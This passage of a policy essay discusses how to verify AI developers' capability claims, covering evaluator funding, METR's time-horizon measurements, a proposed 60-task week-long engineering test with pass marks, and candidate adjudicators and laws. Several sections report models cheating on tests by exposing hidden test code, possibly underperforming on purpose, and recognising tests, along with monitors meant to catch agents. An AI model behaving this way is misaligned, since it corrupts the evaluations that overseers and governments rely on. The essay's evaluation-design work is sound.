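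Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also lists every donation of $70,000 or more. By October 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had given it nearly $48 million, including $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. Depending so heavily on one donor carries its own risks, but this donor is not entering a model in the test.

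### Fees, pooled funds and public money

Public funding keeps the organiser most independent of the entrants, and the sums are small by AI companies' standards. Two years of CASP's grant at the 2024 rate came to about $1.28 million. The 2024 round had more than 150 targets, so the grant paid at most about $8,500 per target, not counting the laboratories' own costs. But a government can end a grant for reasons unrelated to the test's quality.

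Entry fees raise money from the companies that benefit, but the income is uncertain. An organiser charging IOAI's fee would need twelve more models to enter to replace the IOI's €300,000 of sponsorship. A company that expects to do badly can decline to enter and pay nothing, which gives the organiser a reason to keep large companies happy.

In a pooled fund, companies would pay several years in advance according to a fixed formula, and a board without company members would choose and run the tests. If ten companies contributed equally, losing one would cut the budget by a tenth. One member of the IOI's committee suggested spending the proceeds of each year's mirror contest on the following year's olympiad. A pooled fund could likewise spend each year's contributions on the following year's test, so that the organiser has the money before anyone knows the scores. The companies could still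 press together for an easier test, so the fund should also include some public or philanthropic money.

Perhaps the best arrangement would be to pay for salaries and new questions from the pooled fund, and charge each entrant only the cost of its own run. However the test is funded, the organiser should publish each entrant's payments next to the results.

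## Testing capabilities for which there is no contest

In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by the following September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had succeeded by its own measurements. The report defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives some figures from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, including that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

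The September claim and the November figure are compatible, because a system that "can" do a three-day task may succeed one time in five. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its goal, because the goal's definition doesn't specify a success rate and nobody outside the company was responsible for judging the result.

Governments have more reason to care about a claim that AI can do AI research than about a medal, because every other ability may then arrive sooner. The ability to find serious software flaws also matters, because attackers can use it as well as defenders. The steps of a trustworthy test still apply to both abilities, but four things make them harder to carry out.

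### What changes without a contest

The tasks take days, and experts can disagree about whether the result is any good. Automatic tests catch only some faults. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes short research updates called *Notes*. One of them studied code changes that AI agents wrote for a well-known benchmark, and found that about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them top its index of AI capabilities.

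Some questions and answers are too dangerous to publish. A software maintainer who learns of a flaw often keeps it private for weeks while preparing a fix, so an examiner could borrow CASP's method and ask an AI system to find the flaw during that time. But a correct answer would tell an attacker how to break into computers running the program. The examiner would have to run the test on isolated machines, publish only a hash of each answer at first, and release the answer once users had installed the fix. The AI system may also attack something it shouldn't. METR staff have designed a monitor that checks an agent's actions one by one and blocks dangerous ones, and their note lists the remaining gaps in the case for relying on it.

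The strongest models are usually unreleased, so the examiner needs the developer's permission to test them and often to describe the results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary it published in June.

Finally, a developer may want its model to score low, whereas olympiad organizers don't have to worry about contestants failing on purpose. A company benefits from a finding that its model can't yet automate research if it has promised extra security once the model can, or if it needs a regulator's approval to release the model.

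### METR's shrinking yardstick

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR expresses a system's ability as a time horizon. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes.

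Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR had to write the new tasks because the old ones were running out. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a therefore imprecise horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on that set was unreliable. People are also becoming less useful for comparison, because models now usually match or beat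 the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift a 27-hour horizon to as little as 12 hours or as much as 62. That range includes a working week of about 40 hours, so these measurements can't settle a claim about week-long tasks.

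It isn't safe to extrapolate from shorter tasks to longer ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows yet whether difficulty levels off again or rises steeply between a day and a week.

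Judgement is harder still to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to do so. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs as clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

*How to game the METR plot* points out a further weakness of public tasks. The original data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell, and the tasks' topics were public. A developer could train a model on those topics and lengthen its horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

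Models also cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

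A government can't tell from a time horizon how much AI is speeding up research inside a company. Anthropic has a written threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic will treat progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra computing or other inputs.

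This is better than a vague promise, but it still led to a disagreement. In November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it.

The investigation couldn't have settled the matter for outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies in the middle of that range. Anthropic had given METR training metrics, scores for internal models and interviews with staff, which METR called unprecedented access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of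 the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say which of them depended on redacted material, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Counting output is easier but less informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa inferred that individual researchers were more than twice as productive under standard economic assumptions, which is far less than an eightfold gain.

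A randomised experiment is more convincing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot covered only one task, and it had no comparison group working without AI.

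### A protocol for week-long research engineering

Suppose a company wants to announce that its unreleased system "completes week-long research-engineering tasks more often than not". Research engineering is the programming behind AI research, such as rebuilding an experiment or making a training run use less memory. The figures below are illustrative, but an examiner would have to set all of them before the test.

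The tasks come from research groups that have just finished such a task and not yet published it. The examiner collects 60 tasks, with no more than three from any group, so that one group's habits can't decide the result. Each task must have taken somebody between 30 and 50 working hours, including abandoned attempts. This avoids METR's problem with estimated times, because a person has already done the work and recorded the hours. The group writes instructions that a newcomer could follow and keeps everything offline until the test is over. A second engineer reads the instructions to check that nothing essential is missing.

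These tasks are a little harder than they look, because a person who knows a project works faster than a new hire. A job that took an insider 40 hours might take a new hire 60, so the claim should be "a week for somebody who knows the project".

The company registers the hash of the model's weights, the harness and a promise to publish the score whatever it is. The system gets one run per task. The registration also defines cheating, and a run that exploits a bug or reads the hidden tests counts as a failure. METR had to decide how to treat such runs after seeing the results.

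Because the examiner will use each task only once, the company can run the model on its own computers and serve it through an API that keeps no records. A visiting examiner hashes the weights before and after the test. The agent works on the examiner's machines, and the examiner logs every command. The agent can use a stored copy of programming manuals and software libraries but not the live internet. Company staff may not send it anything, and after a crash it resumes from its last saved state.

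The cost cap is $4,000 of model use per task, the price of 40 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The agent also gets as much processor time for experiments as the person had. Without the cost cap, the claim might hold only at a price nobody would pay. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and five days at that rate would cost almost 29 times the cap.

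Two reviewers who work in the field then grade the results. For each task, they see the system's solution and the human one in the same format and in random order, and they run the group's automatic checks on both. They then say whether they would use each solution in their own project after no more than an hour of repairs. If they disagree, a third reviewer decides. The human solutions show whether the standard is reasonable. If reviewers also reject a third of the human solutions, readers should know that before they conclude much from the system's failures.

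#### The pass mark

"More often than not" means a true success rate above 50%, and the examiner sees only a sample. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For an observed rate *p* on *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
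| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 40 of 60 | 67% | 54% to 77% |
| 200 of 300 | 67% | 61% to 72% |

Five out of six is a higher success rate than 40 out of 60, but a system that fails more often than it succeeds could still get five out of six by chance.

The protocol requires the whole interval to lie above 50%, which makes the pass mark 38 out of 60. A system with a true rate of 50% would reach it less than 3% of the time. A system with a true rate of two-thirds would pass only about three times in four. A company can improve those odds by paying for more tasks. With 120 tasks and a pass mark of 71, the same system would pass about 97% of the time.

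Repeated runs on a few tasks are less informative than the same number of runs on different tasks. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, 60 runs spread evenly over ten tasks are about as informative as one run on each of 14 independent tasks.

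#### The appeal

The company has ten working days after receiving the grades to appeal. It can argue that a task was broken, that the equipment failed or that a reviewer ignored the criterion. It cannot argue that a task was unrepresentative, because it accepted the source of the tasks in advance. The groups that supplied the tasks can appeal against passes on the same terms, since the company would not challenge a pass itself. Three people who took no part in the grading decide each appeal, and the examiner publishes all of them.

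If the panel throws out a task, the same rule sets the new pass mark, which would be 36 out of 57 after three tasks were thrown out. If fewer than 55 tasks remain, the test has no result and the company can't announce one.

### Showing that a system cannot do something

When the claim is that a system cannot do something, the upper end of the confidence interval matters instead of the lower end. If a system fails all six tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%. If it fails all 60 tasks in a larger test, the upper limit is 6%. Even that may not be reassuring for an ability such as breaking into computers, where an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

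The larger problem is that a system can fail for reasons other than inability, such as a poor harness, too small a budget or training to refuse. Such failures hurt only the company when it is trying to prove an ability, but they would make a test of inability worthless. To test inability, the examiner should therefore look for the best performance anyone can get, with a generous budget, many attempts and the safeguards off. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently without the usual restrictions, and access to its unedited reasoning. The examiner could also offer a reward to any outside team that gets the system to succeed.

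The model itself might underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this by having an AI system read the model's reasoning. The check made deliberate underperformance seem unlikely and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. These checks were a sensible start, but they depended on OpenAI's honesty and on the model's reasoning being a fair record of what it was doing.

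Both checks get harder as models improve. In later experiments, METR (2026) had one model watch another for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task, and detection depended on how strong each model was. An unreleased model may be stronger than any monitor the examiner can use. METR's staff also reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a system behaves as intended) from tests of capability, often because something in the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on that test and perform normally on the others. Tasks from real projects are harder to recognise as tests, which is another reason to prefer them.

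An examiner can plant easier tasks among the hard ones. If a system that normally writes good code fails a simple step only when the task involves attacking a computer, it is probably holding back or refusing. If its failures increase smoothly with difficulty, inability is a better explanation. No test can prove that nobody will ever get more out of the model, so the examiner should state which harnesses and budgets they tried, and the finding should expire when somebody finds a better method.

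### Who could adjudicate

No existing body has everything the job needs. METR has the most relevant experience with long research tasks and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, particularly for whether they could help with cyberattacks and weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

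| Adjudicator | Access | Independence | Expertise | Legal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | By agreement, sometimes very deep | Non-profit, but companies supply access and tokens and may redact reports | Long software and research tasks | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Public body whose government also wants AI investment | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, safeguards | Cannot compel a test |
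| CAISI | By agreement | Public body in a department that promotes US industry | Measurement and national security | Cannot compel a test |
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | Public regulator | Partly from outside experts | Can evaluate models, restrict them and seek fines |
| Private auditors | By contract | The company being tested usually pays | Varies widely | None |

METR and the UK institute have the most expertise but must ask for access, while the EU AI Office can demand it but relies partly on others for technical knowledge. These bodies can share the work, since METR already provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office and works with the UK institute. Because of these ties, a second opinion from one of them may not be fully independent of the first.

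METR would be a good examiner for the week-long engineering test if its contract let it publish the score without the company's approval. A government institute should run any test of attacks on real infrastructure, because it can handle secret material and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Private auditors could check narrower facts, such as whether the hash matched and the bill stayed under the cap.

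Evaluators have begun to write common terms for such contracts. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) covers AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. The standard addresses evaluators' independence, access and transparency. A company can still choose an evaluator that doesn't follow it.

### What the law requires

The European Commission has the strongest powers to test AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able, through the AI Office, to test a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and to demand access through an API or to the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are meant for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so the AI Office has no duty to confirm a company's claims about what its model can do. The EU's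 voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with some exceptions.

In the United States, the main laws are state laws. METR's guide for laboratory staff covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, along with the European code. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how involved outside evaluators were. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. This could cover a reckless claim that a model can't help with a cyberattack, but California doesn't require the company to let anyone test that claim.

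These laws deal less with exaggerated claims of ability, though ordinary rules on advertising and investment may cover them. Anthropic made its statement about accelerated research in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over materially false statements in an S-1. A social media post carries less legal risk, although it may reach more people.

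Members of Congress put forward three larger proposals in late 2026, and none had become law by 4 December. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
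- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Approval before release would give every developer a reason to score low on dangerous abilities, so the MONITOR Act would depend heavily on good tests of whether a model lacks an ability. Evaluators inside the company could help, because they would see how staff use the model when no examiner is watching. But at METR's current rate, the time horizon would double five times in 18 months, and a test designed for today's models would be of little use by then unless the regulator could change it without a new law.

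### Cost, delay, capture and a race to pass

The 60-task protocol is expensive compared with a benchmark. Model use would cost up to $240,000. Paying the research groups $3,000 a task adds $180,000, and 960 hours of reviewing at $150 an hour adds $144,000. With $200,000 for staff, the total is up to $764,000, before any third reviews or appeals. That is far too much to spend on every claim by every start-up, but modest for the few claims that could change national policy. One researcher spending $23,000 a day on agents would spend about as much in 33 days. Smaller developers could use a shared fund, or make a weaker claim that needs fewer tasks.

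Delay is a more serious objection. METR's ordinary evaluations take at least one or two weeks, and this one might take eight with grading and appeals. At the current rate, the best time horizon would grow by about 40% in eight weeks. The examiner can shorten the delay by collecting tasks all year to keep a pool ready. Meanwhile, a company could announce that it has registered a claim and is awaiting the result. Waiting does no harm if the question is whether to believe an advertisement. If the model may be dangerous, the company should start the test before its own staff use the model widely, since an unreleased model can already write code and run experiments inside the company.

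An evaluator that depends on companies for access may also become reluctant to annoy them. METR's disclosures about approval and redaction are a partial defence, because they show readers where a company had control. Fixing the pass mark in advance is a stronger defence, because it leaves the evaluator little room to be lenient. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full acceleration report. A subpoena would give Congress the redacted material, but companies might then share less with evaluators the next time, unless the law also required them to cooperate.

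The last worry is that an official test would become a prize, and that a company might hurry to have the first certified automated researcher and train for the test at the expense of safety. Companies are already racing without such a test, and OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An examiner can avoid adding much to the race by awarding no medals, publishing no ranking and releasing all results on fixed dates. Setting new tasks for each round makes narrow training less useful. For the most dangerous abilities, the examiner could report the exact score only to governments and tell the public only whether the system had crossed the threshold. Competitors would still learn from a positive result that the ability is achievable, which is sometimes the most useful information they could get.
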